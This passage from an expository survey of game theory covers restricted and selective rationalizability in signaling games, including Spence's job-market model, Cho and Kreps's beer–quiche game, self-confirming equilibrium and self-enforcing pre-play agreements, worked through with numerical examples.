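
$$\mu(\text{low}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p}{p+q}>0,$$

while Δ requires this probability to be zero. The receiver has no allowed belief left, and the solution is empty. Both types of sender still have strategies, so the trouble is not that a type he must consider possible has disappeared. It comes from what he now knows the low type will do.

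Weakening the receiver's trust only postpones the contradiction. Suppose he initially gives the low type a probability of 5 per cent and must be at least 90 per cent sure of the high type after silence. Some beliefs then survive round 3, because he can be up to 95 per cent sure of the high type after silence if he expects high types to stay silent too. But the high type does better by proving her type than by being believed with at most 95 per cent probability, so in round 4 she proves it. In round 5 he must therefore read silence as low, which violates the restriction and leaves the solution empty. The same happens with any fixed minimum above zero, because a receiver with any initial doubt ends up reading silence as low.

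If we instead drop the requirement on the receiver's initial belief and keep his certainty after silence, a solution exists. In round 3 he can be certain from the start that the sender's type is high, and he then has no reason to change his mind after silence. The high type may prove her type or stay silent, the low type stays silent, and the receiver's estimate after silence is 1.

The restriction concerned only what the receiver infers from silence, but it also determines his initial belief. By round 3 he must give the low type zero probability before the game begins. If the sender's type is low, she deceives him completely. An analyst who wrote down "trusts silence" probably did not mean to restrict his initial belief this way.

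### Education as a signal

Each restriction on what the receiver may infer from silence applies at a single point of the game. In the job-market model, which goes back to Michael Spence, a natural restriction compares what an employer would believe after different moves.

A worker has low ability $\theta_L$ or high ability $\theta_H$, which only she knows. She chooses an amount of education $e\ge 0$, and the employer sees it and sets a wage $w$. In Battigalli's version education makes her more productive, and her output is $e\theta$. The payoffs are

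$$\text{worker: } w-c(\theta,e),\qquad \text{employer: } -(e\theta-w)^2.$$

Each additional unit of education costs the worker more than the last, and education costs less for more able workers. The employer's best choice is to pay a wage equal to the output he expects, so the wage per unit of education equals the ability he expects.

Δ requires that the probability the employer assigns to high ability never falls as education rises. The wage per unit is therefore a non-decreasing function of education with values between $\theta_L$ and $\theta_H$. Apart from a technical condition, Δ does not restrict the worker's beliefs.

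Write $e^*(\theta)$ for the education that a worker of ability $\theta$ would choose if the employer could see her ability. The result depends on whether a low-ability worker would want to pass for an able one at the able worker's preferred education. If she would not, that is, if

$$\theta_L e^*(\theta_L)-c(\theta_L,e^*(\theta_L))\;>\;\theta_H e^*(\theta_H)-c(\theta_L,e^*(\theta_H)),$$

then each type's only surviving choice is $e^*(\theta)$. Economists call an outcome separating when the types choose differently, and this one is the most efficient of its kind, since nobody studies merely to impress the employer. The condition holds when the two abilities are far enough apart.

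Let the cost be $e^2/(2\theta)$, so that $e^*(\theta)=\theta^2$, and let the abilities be 1 and 2. If the employer could see ability, the less able worker would choose 1 and earn a payoff of 0.5, and the more able worker would choose 4 and earn 4. If the less able worker imitated the more able one, she would get a wage of 8 at a cost of 8, for a payoff of 0. This is less than 0.5, so the condition holds.

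| Round | Education, ability 1 | Education, ability 2 | Wage per unit of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything | anything | from 1 to 2, never falling |
| 2 | 1 to 3.73 | 2 to 7.46 | as before |
| 3 | as before | as before | 1 below 2, and 2 above 3.73 |
| 4 | 1, or 2 to 3.73 | 4 | as before |
| 5 | as before | as before | 1 up to 3.73, and 2 above |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | as before |

The upper limits in round 2 are the levels of education beyond which even a wage of 2 per unit doesn't make up for the cost. A less able worker would rather take a payoff of 0.5 than go beyond 3.73. In round 3 the employer therefore knows that anyone who chooses more than 3.73 is able and anyone who chooses less than 2 is not. The able worker can now choose 4 and receive her full output, which is the best outcome she can hope for. Education between 2 and 3.73 then indicates low ability, so the less able worker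 goes back to 1.

Now let the abilities be 1 and 1.25. The able worker's preferred education falls to about 1.56, and a less able worker who imitated her there would get about 0.73 instead of 0.5, so the condition fails. (With this cost function, it holds when the higher ability is more than about 1.84 times the lower.)

The first three rounds run much as before. A less able worker never goes beyond 2, so the employer pays 1.25 per unit above that level. By choosing slightly more than 2, the able worker can make sure of a payoff just under 0.9. This gives bounds on what she does in round 4:

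- She does not go above 2, because she could study a little less and still prove that she is able.
- She does not go below 1.5. A wage that gave her 0.9 at such a level would have to be so high per unit that she would want more education, and more education never lowers the wage per unit.

The more able worker may still choose any education level from 1.5 to 2. Education below 1.5 now reveals low ability, so a less able worker chooses either 1 or a level from 1.5 to 2, and the elimination stops.

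Both types may choose an education level of 1.75, for example. The less able worker may get more education than the able one if she expects the higher wage to begin only at 2 while the able worker expects it to begin at a lower level. The employer must believe that more education never indicates lower ability, but the workers' choices need not fit this belief. The Intuitive Criterion, a refinement of equilibrium, selects only 1 for the less able worker and 2 for the able one.

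The restriction on the employer's inferences does not change the final outcome in the first example. Without it, the employer would still conclude that a worker with an education of 4 was able, because imitation at that level is too expensive. The able worker would choose 4, and the less able one would end up at 1. In the second example, the restriction raises the lower bound on the able worker's education from 1.125 to 1.5. Without it, she might choose 1.125 because she expects the employer to pay well for exactly that amount and badly for slightly more.

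Battigalli uses the naïve version of the procedure in this paper, but it causes no problem in this model because the wage per unit reveals exactly what the employer believes after each level of education. The employer therefore cannot justify the same wages by different inferences from one round to the next.

### Checking that a solution exists

Neither existence theorem covers these models, so the analyst has to check that allowed beliefs exist at every round. In a signaling game, the analyst first lists the types that could still send each message. The receiver needs a single belief system in Δ that, after every message that some type could still send, assigns probability 1 to the types that could still send it. This system must also follow Bayes' rule, starting from an initial belief that assigns probability 1 to the surviving pairs of type and message. The sender needs at least one belief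 in Δ that assigns probability 1 to the receiver's surviving strategies and has a best reply.

The trusting receiver fails because of Bayes' rule. A restriction can also fail because it rules out the combination of inferences that the receiver must draw after two different messages. Suppose the employer of workers with abilities 1 and 2 believes that education never raises the probability of high ability, perhaps because he thinks weak candidates get more education. In round 2 a less able worker might choose 0.3, expecting a good wage per unit up to that point and a bad one beyond. An able worker would not, since she can do better with an education of 2 even at the lowest wage. She might choose 3, which is never worthwhile for a less able worker. In round 3 the employer must therefore be certain of low ability after 0.3 and of high ability after 3. His restriction forbids this, so the solution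 is empty, whereas the opposite restriction, that education never lowers the probability of high ability, is harmless.

When there are many types or rounds, it is easier to guess a belief system that survives every round and prove by induction that it does. Battigalli does this for the disclosure game with many types. The receiver starts out certain that the sender will state her type exactly. If she makes a vague statement, he becomes certain that she is the worst type it allows. These beliefs satisfy mild skepticism. Suppose that, after some round, the worst type consistent with each statement might still make that statement, and the receiver's best reply to these beliefs has survived. His beliefs then put all their weight on surviving pairs of types and statements, so the same reply survives the next round. A sender who expects this reply gets the same estimate from every statement for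 which she is the worst type, and she cannot do better, so all those statements survive for her as well. The same argument applies to every later round.

The induction over rounds is necessary because the strong procedure can eliminate even strategies that support one another, as it does with Out and S in the unrestricted game where the outside option is worth 3.

In the job-market example with abilities 1 and 2, a suitable guess is that the employer infers low ability from an education of up to 3.73 and high ability from anything above that. His probability of high ability never falls as education rises, and at every level that some worker could still choose, he infers a type that could choose it. The low-ability worker's best reply is 1 and the high-ability worker's is 4. When choices are continuous, the exact form of the guess matters because a best reply may not exist. With abilities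 1 and 1.25, if the employer pays the higher rate only above 2, the abler worker has no best reply, since she wants to exceed 2 by as little as possible. If he also pays it at 2, her best reply is 2.

The check is easiest when Δ only requires a player to leave some probability on behaviour that the elimination can never remove. Mild skepticism qualifies because a low type does at least as well by staying silent as by proving her type to a rational receiver. Battigalli reports another case from Siniscalchi's work on ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. Without restrictions, strong rationalizability does not exclude equilibria in which bidders stay in at prices above their own valuation. Siniscalchi assumes that bidders treat their rivals as independent and initially consider every valuation possible. He also assumes that, during the auction, a bidder who thinks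 a rival's valuation may equal the current price also thinks this rival may quit before the price goes up. Together these assumptions give the textbook result that everyone stays in until the price reaches her valuation. The last restriction is safe because a bidder whose valuation equals the price has nothing to gain by staying, so quitting is a best reply whatever she believes.

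## Beer or quiche: beliefs that must match an observed pattern of play

In the disclosure and job-market games, the analyst decided what a message should suggest to the receiver. The restrictions can instead come from a record of past play, so new players have to interpret only the moves that nobody has made before. If the solution is empty, players who reason as the procedure assumes cannot all expect the recorded pattern to continue. An empty solution therefore identifies equilibrium outcomes that are inconsistent with forward induction.

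### The game

The standard example comes from a 1987 article by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. A sender is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpish with probability 0.1, and only she knows which. She chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver sees her choice before deciding whether to fight her. She gets 1 for having her favourite breakfast, which is beer if she is surly and quiche if she is wimpish, and another 2 for avoiding a fight. The receiver gets 1 if he fights a wimpish sender or leaves a surly one alone. In each pair of payoffs, the sender's comes first.

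| Sender | Beer, fight | Beer, no fight | Quiche, fight | Quiche, no fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wimpish | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If Δ contains only the 90/10 split, the procedure eliminates only the strategy of fighting whether the sender has beer or quiche. A receiver who starts out 90 per cent sure that the sender is surly cannot expect both breakfasts to indicate that she is probably wimpish. All other strategies survive, so either type may choose either breakfast.

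The game has one equilibrium in which both types have quiche and another in which both have beer. In each, the receiver would fight a sender who had the other breakfast, because he would take her for a wimp.

### A record of quiche and a record of beer

Suppose that, in the observed pattern of play, both types always have quiche and the receiver never fights them. Δ then requires the sender to be certain that she can have quiche without a fight. The receiver must initially give probability 0.9 to a surly sender who has quiche and 0.1 to a wimpish sender who has quiche. Δ does not restrict either player's beliefs about what happens after beer.

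| Round | Surly sender | Wimpish sender | Receiver after beer | Receiver after quiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beer or quiche | quiche | fight or not | no fight |
| 2 | beer or quiche | quiche | no fight | no fight |
| 3 | beer | quiche | no fight | no fight |
| 4 | beer | quiche | nothing left | nothing left |

In round 1 the wimpish sender expects 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer. The surly sender expects 2 from quiche, and beer would give her 3 without a fight or 1 with one, so she may choose either. In round 2 the receiver concludes that only a surly sender would have beer, so he does not fight a sender who has it. In round 3 the surly sender expects this and has beer. In round 4 the receiver must be certain that she does, but Δ requires him to give probability 0.9 to a surly sender who has quiche. No belief meets both requirements, so the solution is empty.

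Battigalli and Siniscalchi use this case to show how the procedure can reject an equilibrium. If the 90/10 split is the only restriction on beliefs, a surly sender may still have quiche because she fears a fight after beer. But she cannot keep that fear if she knows that the receiver expects everyone to have quiche and treats beer as a deliberate choice.

Now suppose the record shows both types having beer without a fight.

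| Round | Surly sender | Wimpish sender | Receiver after beer | Receiver after quiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beer | beer or quiche | no fight | fight or not |
| 2 | beer | beer or quiche | no fight | fight |
| 3 | beer | beer | no fight | fight |

This time the surly sender already gets the most she can, and only the wimpish sender might gain by switching to quiche. The receiver therefore takes quiche as proof that the sender is wimpish and fights her. The wimpish sender expects this and has beer, which matches the observed pattern of play. In round 4 the receiver can still hold the belief that Δ requires, and the procedure stops with a nonempty solution.

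Both records restrict only initial beliefs, but these are about behaviour as well as types. Therefore, the theorem that guarantees a solution when Δ restricts only initial beliefs about types does not apply.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Write $\zeta$ for the recorded distribution over payoff types and paths of play. A player's initial belief agrees with $\zeta$ if, at every point $h$ that play reaches with positive probability under $\zeta$, the belief implies the recorded probabilities of the opponent's type and next action:

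$$\mu_i(\theta_{-i},a_{-i}\mid h)=\zeta(\theta_{-i},a_{-i}\mid h)\quad\text{whenever }\zeta(h)>0.$$

Battigalli and Siniscalchi consider records that give every type positive probability and could have come from two players whose types and choices are independent of each other.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, players choose best replies to beliefs that are consistent with what they observe. A distribution $\zeta$ is a self-confirming equilibrium distribution if some pair of possibly random strategies satisfies two conditions. The pair must generate $\zeta$, and each type of each player must have a belief that agrees with $\zeta$ and makes all of that type's strategies in the pair best replies. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be wrong, and different types may disagree about them.

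Battigalli and Catonini (2022), in *The Epistemic Spirit of Divinity*, give a game in which that disagreement matters. A sender of type $x$ or $y$ can send a safe message, and the response on record gives her 1. She can also send a risky message, which the receiver may answer with $a$, giving 3 to type $x$ and 0 to type $y$, or with $b$, giving 0 to $x$ and 3 to $y$. The receiver is indifferent between all his responses. If both types always send the safe message, the record is self-confirming, because $x$ may expect $b$ and $y$ may expect $a$. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because $x$ sends the safe message only if $a$ has probability at most 1/3, $y$ does so only if $a$ has probability at least 2/3, and no single probability satisfies both conditions.

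Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that if Δ requires beliefs to agree with $\zeta$ and the solution is nonempty, then $\zeta$ is a self-confirming equilibrium distribution. This holds in every finite two-player game of the kind they study, where players see all past moves but not each other's types.

This is because we can turn each surviving pair of payoff type and strategy into one Harsanyi type, with an allowed belief that supports its strategy and gives probability 1 to the opponent's surviving pairs. The result is a Bayesian equilibrium in which everybody's beliefs agree with $\zeta$.

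One still has to find a single belief for each payoff type. Suppose a belief $\mu$ supports strategy $s$, a belief $\mu'$ supports strategy $s'$, and both strategies contribute to the record. Both beliefs agree with $\zeta$, so each strategy has the same expected payoff under $\mu$ as under $\mu'$. Since $s$ is at least as good as $s'$ under $\mu$, and $s'$ is at least as good as $s$ under $\mu'$, the two strategies are equally good and either belief supports both.

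The converse fails even in the entry game, which has no private information. Suppose every firm on record stays out of the monopolist's market. This pattern is self-confirming, because a firm that fears a fight never finds out whether the monopolist would fight. But a rational monopolist acquiesces after entry, so the firm enters in round 2. In round 3 the monopolist must be certain of entry, which contradicts the record, so the solution is empty.

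A record that is not even self-confirming can fail earlier. Suppose surly senders have beer and avoid a fight, while wimpish senders have quiche and get into one. A wimpish sender who believes this record expects a payoff of 2 from beer and 1 from quiche. Round 1 therefore eliminates quiche for her, so the receiver has no allowed belief in round 2.

### The Iterated Intuitive Criterion

Battigalli and Siniscalchi identify exactly which observed patterns of play survive in signaling games, using the Iterated Intuitive Criterion, a test that Cho and Kreps devised for equilibria.

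Let $u^\zeta(\theta)$ be the average payoff of type $\theta$ in the record, and take a message $m$ that nobody sends. Start with all types, $T^0$, and all responses, $R^0$. In each step, keep the types that could still do at least as well with $m$ as in the record:

$$T^{n+1}=\{\theta\in T^n:\ \max_{a\in R^n}u_1(\theta,m,a)\ \ge\ u^\zeta(\theta)\}.$$

Let $R^{n+1}$ contain the responses to $m$ that are best for some belief about the types in $T^n$. If $T^n$ is empty, let $R^{n+1} = R^n$. The record passes if, for every unused message and every type, at least one remaining response gives that type no more than $u^\zeta(\theta)$.

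Suppose the observed pattern is that both types of sender choose quiche and the receiver does not fight. Beer could give the wimpish sender at most 2, less than the 3 she already gets, so a receiver who sees beer concludes that the sender is surly and does not fight. The surly sender would then get 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so the pattern fails. Now suppose both types choose beer and the receiver does not fight. Quiche could never make the surly sender better off, so a receiver who sees quiche concludes that the sender is wimpish and fights. Both types would then do worse with quiche than with beer, so this pattern passes.

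Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, when beliefs must agree with $\zeta$, the solution of a signaling game is nonempty if and only if $\zeta$ is a self-confirming equilibrium distribution that passes the Iterated Intuitive Criterion. They add that passing the original Intuitive Criterion corresponds to surviving four rounds. The quiche record fails in the fourth round.

For the proof, one can keep track of each message separately, listing the types that might still send it and the responses it might still get. This works because Δ does not link the receiver's beliefs after different unused messages. Suppose each type can still justify the messages she sends in the record. Then the procedure and the criterion eliminate the same types and responses for an unused message $m$:

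- If a type might still send $m$, some remaining response must give her at least $u^\zeta(\theta)$, because otherwise she would prefer her recorded message.
- If there is such a response, she can expect it after $m$. After every other message, she can expect whatever made her recorded message optimal. Sending $m$ is then a best reply.
- In both procedures, the remaining responses are the receiver's best replies to beliefs about the remaining types.

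Suppose the solution is nonempty. The receiver must give every recorded combination of type and message its recorded probability, so all these combinations have survived. Each type can therefore expect surviving responses to unused messages that give her no reason to send them, which is what the criterion requires. Conversely, suppose the record is self-confirming and passes the criterion. Then each type can always expect such responses, so her recorded messages survive every round and the receiver can always hold the belief that Δ requires.

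Some of these arguments adapt work by Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), who replaced the equilibrium path of a signaling game with a sure payoff. The sender then chooses between taking that payoff and sending a message outside the equilibrium. The surly sender therefore faces a problem like Ann's, since she can have quiche for a sure 2 or try beer and hope the receiver understands why.

### Why a record cannot bring back an excluded outcome

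Making Ann pessimistic about Bob's reply led to an outcome that the unrestricted procedure had excluded. Catonini proves that this cannot happen in games with known payoffs where everybody sees all past moves, if the restriction is belief in a particular path of play. When each player strongly believes that the others follow their part of the path, every outcome of strong Δ-rationalizability is also an outcome of strong rationalizability.

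In Ann and Bob's game, where staying out gives Ann 3, there are three records to compare.

- **Ann always stays out.** Bob must start out certain of this, but his beliefs after In are free, and so are Ann's beliefs about him. The rounds go as they did without restrictions, so Ann goes in. Bob must then be certain of this, which contradicts the record, and the solution is empty.
- **They always meet at S.** Ann expects 1 from meeting there and therefore prefers to stay out. In round 2 Bob can no longer expect her to go in, so the solution is empty.
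- **They always meet at B.** The solution is In-B for Ann and B for Bob, as it is without restrictions.

Ann's pessimism was never checked because it concerned Bob's reply to a move that she then never made. Belief in a path, by contrast, concerns only moves along that path. If the procedure eliminates one of those moves, the players can no longer hold the required belief and the solution is empty. If all the moves survive, each further round checks the belief against what more sophisticated opponents would do.

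The proof must also show that the unrestricted procedure does not eliminate a path that survives the restricted one. If it did, then at some round a player would have a deviation that gave her a higher payoff than the path, no matter which surviving reaction she expected. The other players would not have expected this deviation, so they could react to it with any continuation that had survived. Catonini shows, by induction on how much of the game is left, that some play after the deviation would then also survive in the restricted procedure. The deviation would therefore lead to an outcome of the restricted procedure, which contradicts the assumption that it leads away from those outcomes.

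His more general theorem allows any restriction that depends only on what players expect along the paths that finally survive. He points out that this is hard to use in practice, because one has to run the whole procedure to learn which paths survive. That step isn't needed when the restriction is belief in a single path.

### Reaching beer without a record

If beliefs must match the beer record, the outcome is beer, but this restriction also assumes that everybody expects beer. Battigalli and Prestipino reach the same outcome from restrictions that do not specify what most people choose. They distinguish two situations that economists usually treat as equivalent.

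In one, chance determines whether the sender is surly. For example, an experimenter could draw a ball from an urn with 90 balls marked "surly" and 10 marked "wimp", and show it only to the sender. Δ requires both players to know these odds. It also requires the sender to believe, before the draw, that the receiver's strategy is independent of the ball. The sender's strategy now specifies what she would do after seeing each type of ball.

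1. The surly sender has quiche only if she thinks a fight is at least 50 percentage points more likely after beer than after quiche. The wimpish sender has beer only if she thinks the reverse. Since the ball does not change what she expects of the receiver, she cannot plan to do both, so "quiche if surly, beer if wimpish" drops out. The receiver drops the strategy of always fighting.
2. Two remaining plans could lead to beer, "always beer" and "beer only if surly". After beer the receiver is therefore at least 90 per cent sure that the sender is surly, and he does not fight.
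3. The surly sender has beer, so "always quiche" drops out.
4. Only "beer only if surly" could still lead to quiche. The receiver takes quiche as proof of a wimp and fights.
5. The sender always has beer.

Round 2 also assumes that the receiver treats the sender's plan as independent of the ball. The step fails without this assumption, although Battigalli and Prestipino regard it as a harmless addition. If the receiver did not assume independence, he could believe that the sender follows "always quiche" whenever the ball is surly and "always beer" whenever it is wimpish. Both plans survive round 1, yet after seeing beer he would be certain that he faced a wimp.

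In the other situation, the sender is surly or wimpish from the start, and her type is not drawn at random. She has no belief about her own type, so one cannot require her expectations about the receiver to be independent of it. Battigalli and Prestipino instead require the receiver to be 90 per cent sure initially that she is surly, and to think her more likely surly than wimpish if she has beer.

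1. The receiver never fights after beer.
2. The surly sender has beer.
3. The receiver takes quiche as proof of a wimp and fights.
4. The wimpish sender has beer too.

This takes one round fewer because Δ supplies the inference that took two rounds to derive from independence. Δ is therefore a more direct assumption about the answer. But not every inference can be assumed this way. Suppose Δ instead required the receiver to believe that a sender who has quiche is more likely to be surly than wimpish. He would not fight after quiche, so the wimpish sender would have it. He would then take beer as proof of a surly sender, so the surly sender would have beer. In round 5 he would have to expect quiche only from wimpish senders, which violates the restriction, so the solution would be empty.

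Battigalli and Prestipino mention that, in the situation without a draw, the receiver could instead believe that the sender's expectations about him do not depend on her type. This is a belief about her beliefs, and the restriction set Δ covers only beliefs about types and strategies, so Δ cannot express it.

### Independent beliefs and divinity

Battigalli and Catonini combine this assumption about the sender's expectations with a record of play. They extend the procedure to restrict what the receiver believes about the sender's beliefs. He must treat her beliefs as independent of her type, both at the start and when he tries to explain an unexpected message.

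The game with the safe and the risky message now has an empty solution. The record requires both types to send the safe message, but no single expectation about the receiver makes this optimal for both. The receiver therefore cannot explain the record if he treats the sender's expectations as independent of her type. More generally, Battigalli and Catonini show that every record that survives comes from an equilibrium in which one expectation about the receiver keeps all types on the recorded path. A surviving record must therefore be a Nash equilibrium outcome, not just a self-confirming one.

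They wanted to find the reasoning behind Divine Equilibrium, a refinement that Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed in 1987. Roughly, if every expectation that tempts one type to deviate also tempts another type at least as much, the receiver must not treat the deviation as evidence for the less tempted type. The independence assumption gives a weaker test, which all divine equilibrium outcomes and some others pass.

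Their example is a job market with good and bad employees, who are equally common. An employee can stop after a bachelor's degree or continue to a master's or a PhD. The employer then offers position 1, 2 or 3, with pay and responsibility rising from 1 to 3. The employee's payoff is listed first.

| Employee and degree | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, bachelor's | 0, 3 | 4, 2 | 9, 0 |
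| Good, master's | −2, 3 | 2, 5 | 7, 3 |
| Bad, master's | −3, 3 | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Good, PhD | −5, 3 | −1, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Bad, PhD | −8, 3 | −4, 2 | 1, 0 |

Suppose that in the observed pattern of play, everyone stops after the bachelor's degree and gets position 1. The good employee always gets 1 more from a master's than the bad one does, so any expectation about the employer's offer that would make the bad employee want a master's would make the good one want it more. Under divinity, the employer must therefore think a master's graduate is at least as likely to be good as bad. He then offers position 2, so the good employee continues to a master's, which contradicts the observed pattern.

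But employees can also deviate by doing a PhD. Suppose the employer believes that any employee who gets extra education expected position 2 after a master's and position 3 after a PhD. A good employee would then expect a payoff of 2 from a master's and 4 from a PhD, so she would do the PhD. A bad employee would expect 1 from either. The employer therefore infers that an employee with a master's is bad and offers her position 1. If bad employees choose between the two degrees at random, a PhD holder is good with probability 2/3, and position 2 is a best offer. Neither offer makes extra education worthwhile, so the record is not ruled out.

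Divinity excludes it because that test evaluates the master's without considering who would rather do a PhD. Divinity also requires the sender to expect responses that are all optimal for the same receiver belief. Battigalli and Catonini see no good basis for that certainty. A sender who deviates on purpose does not expect the equilibrium response to her deviation, so she cannot infer the receiver's belief from the equilibrium.

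### Where the record comes from

All the results about records assume that play has settled into a pattern and that new players can observe types as well as moves. So in the breakfast game, someone would have to find out how many of the people who ate quiche and avoided a duel were surly.

If the statistics are less detailed, people can keep playing in a way they would abandon if they saw fuller records. In an example from Battigalli and Siniscalchi, player 1 can choose $u$, which gives him 2, or $d$, which gives him 4 if player 2 goes right and 0 if she goes left. One type of player 2 always goes left, and the other, which is twice as common, always goes right. Everyone in the role of player 1 chooses $u$, and all players get 2. If only payoffs are public, player 1 can keep believing that the type who goes left is more common. He would learn from a record of types and moves that $d$ earns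 8/3 on average.

Requiring beliefs to match the record exactly also means that a few mistakes by players can make the solution empty. Suppose the beer record also included one wimpish sender in a hundred who had quiche and got into a fight. Her choice earned 1 when beer would have earned 2, so round 1 eliminates it. Δ still requires the receiver to give it positive probability, so the solution is empty in round 2. Any real data set will contain a few such cases, so an analyst would have to require beliefs to be close to the frequencies instead of equal to them. With a small enough margin, the solution is nonempty again for the beer record but still empty for the quiche record, because the quiche record's contradiction in round 4 involves a probability of 0.9.

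The assumption of a settled population is harder to defend for the records that fail. If everyone has quiche, the record contains no evidence about beer, and a surly sender who fears a fight will try it only if she trusts the receiver to work out that a wimp would not have beer. If few people reason that far, the population could keep having quiche for a long time. An empty solution therefore does not predict that the pattern will break down soon, or what would replace it.

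In a first encounter, the players have no observed frequencies for their beliefs to match. An experimenter who uses the urn can still tell both players the odds. It is also reasonable to assume independent beliefs there, because the sender can think about the receiver before she sees the ball. That justification is missing in a population where people already know their own types. Battigalli and Catonini suggest that the receiver may assume independence anyway if he sees no clear way for the sender's type to influence her expectations. This seems doubtful for surly and wimpish people, who may well differ in how often they expect a fight.

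## Agreements before play: what a surprised player stops believing first

Players who meet for the first time have no past play to learn from, but they can often talk before they start. If no court will enforce their agreement, it can affect play only through what they expect of each other. An analyst can therefore model the agreement as a restriction Δ on beliefs, which requires each player to expect the others to do what they said. If a player makes a move that no rational player who trusted the agreement would make, the others must conclude either that she is irrational or that she never trusted the agreement. Under strong Δ-rationalizability, they stop believing that she is rational and still believe that she trusted the agreement.

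### A bribe and a warning

*Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings* (Catonini, 2018) shows with a small game that the opposite choice can reverse the prediction. Ann can try to bribe Bob, a public officer. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, Bob can report her or accept. If he reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, Ann can go through with her plan, which gives each of them 1, or confess to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3.

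Δ requires Ann to be certain at the start that Bob would report her if she offered a bribe, and does not restrict Bob's beliefs. Under strong Δ-rationalizability, Ann's only strategy that survives round 1 is to offer no bribe. If she offers one anyway, none of her surviving strategies includes that move, so Bob may think that she is irrational and would confess if he accepted, in which case he reports her. Ann can therefore still expect to be reported, and she offers no bribe.

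Now suppose Bob keeps believing that Ann is rational. If she offers a bribe, he concludes that she did not expect him to report her. He also expects her to go through with her plan if he accepts, so he accepts. But then Ann cannot be certain that he would report her, and no solution is left.

Catonini illustrates each case with a story. In a society with a firm convention that officers report bribes, Bob has good reason to think Ann is irrational if she offers him one. If people don't generally regard officers as incorruptible and Bob has only said that he would report her, he will more likely think she didn't believe him. The payoffs and Δ are the same in both stories. Catonini uses the term epistemic priority for the ranking that determines which belief a surprised player keeps.

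### Selective Rationalizability

Catonini's own procedure, Selective Rationalizability, runs strong rationalizability to the end without restrictions and only then introduces Δ. Take two players with known payoffs. Let $S_i^m$ be player $i$'s strategies that survive $m$ rounds without restrictions, and $S_i^\infty$ those that survive all rounds. Set $T_i^0=S_i^\infty$. For $n\ge1$, a strategy $s_i$ belongs to $T_i^n$ if there is a belief system $\mu_i\in\Delta_i$ such that

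- $s_i$ is a sequential best reply to $\mu_i$,
- $\mu_i$ strongly believes $T_{-i}^q$ for every $q<n$, and
- $\mu_i$ strongly believes $S_{-i}^m$ for every $m$.

The last condition gives priority to rationality. Whatever a player sees, she assumes her opponent has done as many rounds of reasoning about rationality as the moves allow, even if this means that the opponent did not believe the agreement. In the bribery game, three unrestricted rounds leave Ann only the strategy of bribing and going through with it, and leave Bob only the strategy of accepting. The last condition then requires Ann to be certain that Bob accepts, while Δ requires her to be certain that he reports her, so $T^1$ contains no strategy for her.

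With more than two players, Catonini applies strong belief to each opponent separately. Otherwise one player's deviation would leave everyone free to doubt that the others would carry out their threats.

Requiring players to keep both beliefs, instead of ranking them, fails even in games where both procedures make the same prediction. Suppose Ann goes left or right, and Bob then chooses whether to cooperate. If he cooperates, each gets 2 after left or 1 after right. Otherwise, both get nothing. Ann expects him to cooperate after left. Both procedures predict that she goes left and he cooperates. But if she went right, Bob could not believe both that she was rational and that she had expected 2 from going left. Assuming that he would hold both beliefs is therefore contradictory, even though the predicted play never reaches that point.

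### How far apart the two procedures are

In the game where Ann can either stay out or go in and try to meet Bob at B or S, suppose Bob announces before play that he will choose S.

| Value of Out | Agreement | Strong Δ-rationalizability | Selective Rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ann expects S | Out; B or S | empty |
| 0.5 | Ann expects S, and Bob expects In-S | In-S; S | In-S; S |

When Out is worth 3, reasoning about rationality alone leads the players to meet at B, which contradicts the announcement. When Out is worth 0.5, that reasoning eliminates only Out, so an agreement can settle where they meet without contradicting anything the players have worked out. Ann's expectation alone would be enough, because Bob could infer from it that she will choose S.

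When the selective solution is empty, the players may fall back on some strategy that survives without restrictions, or they may still use the agreement for as many steps as they can. Catonini (2017) leaves this open in a short version of the paper.

Every outcome of the selective procedure is strongly rationalizable, whereas strong Δ-rationalizability can yield outcomes that are not. The ranking makes no difference if the agreement consists only of a path of play. Catonini proves that in this case, for games with known payoffs where everybody sees all past moves, the two procedures predict the same outcomes or both predict none.

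One might expect that an agreement that fails when players never doubt it would also fail when they give it up more readily. Catonini has a counterexample. Ann can stop the game, which gives each player 2, or continue. Bob can then stop, which gives each of them 3, or continue to a simultaneous choice:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
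| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 4 |

Bob promises to stop, and Ann threatens not to play Down if he continues. If Bob believes the threat, he can gain from continuing only by playing Centre and hoping that Ann plays Middle. Under strong Δ-rationalizability, Ann must therefore expect Bob to play Centre if he continues, and her best reply to Centre is Down. Bob can then no longer believe her threat, so the solution is empty.

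Under the selective procedure, the players first reason about rationality alone. Bob never continues with a plan to play Left, because that gives him at most 1. Ann therefore never plays Middle, and so Bob never plays Centre. If he continues, she concludes that he plans to play Right and hopes she will play Down, so he did not believe her threat to play Up. Up is then as good for her as Down, so she can carry out the threat. Bob can therefore believe it, and he stops. In a larger game of this kind, both solutions are nonempty but have no outcome in common. Under strong Δ-rationalizability, Ann stops at once, and she gets 4 and Bob gets 6. Under the selective version, Bob stops and each gets 5.

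### Agreements that players will keep

Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2021, uses the selective procedure to find out which agreements hold. An agreement $e$ names, for each player, a set of strategies from which she promises to choose. It may also name wider sets for a player who has already broken her first promise. Let $T_e$ be the strategy profiles that survive when Δ is belief in the agreement, $e^0$ the profiles in which everybody keeps the first promise, and $\zeta$ the function that assigns to each profile its path of play. The agreement is *credible* if $T_e\neq\varnothing$. A credible agreement is *self-enforcing* if

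$$\zeta(T_e)=\zeta(T_e\cap e^0).$$

Players who believe in a credible agreement may still break it. If the agreement is self-enforcing, everyone keeps to it on every path they might take.

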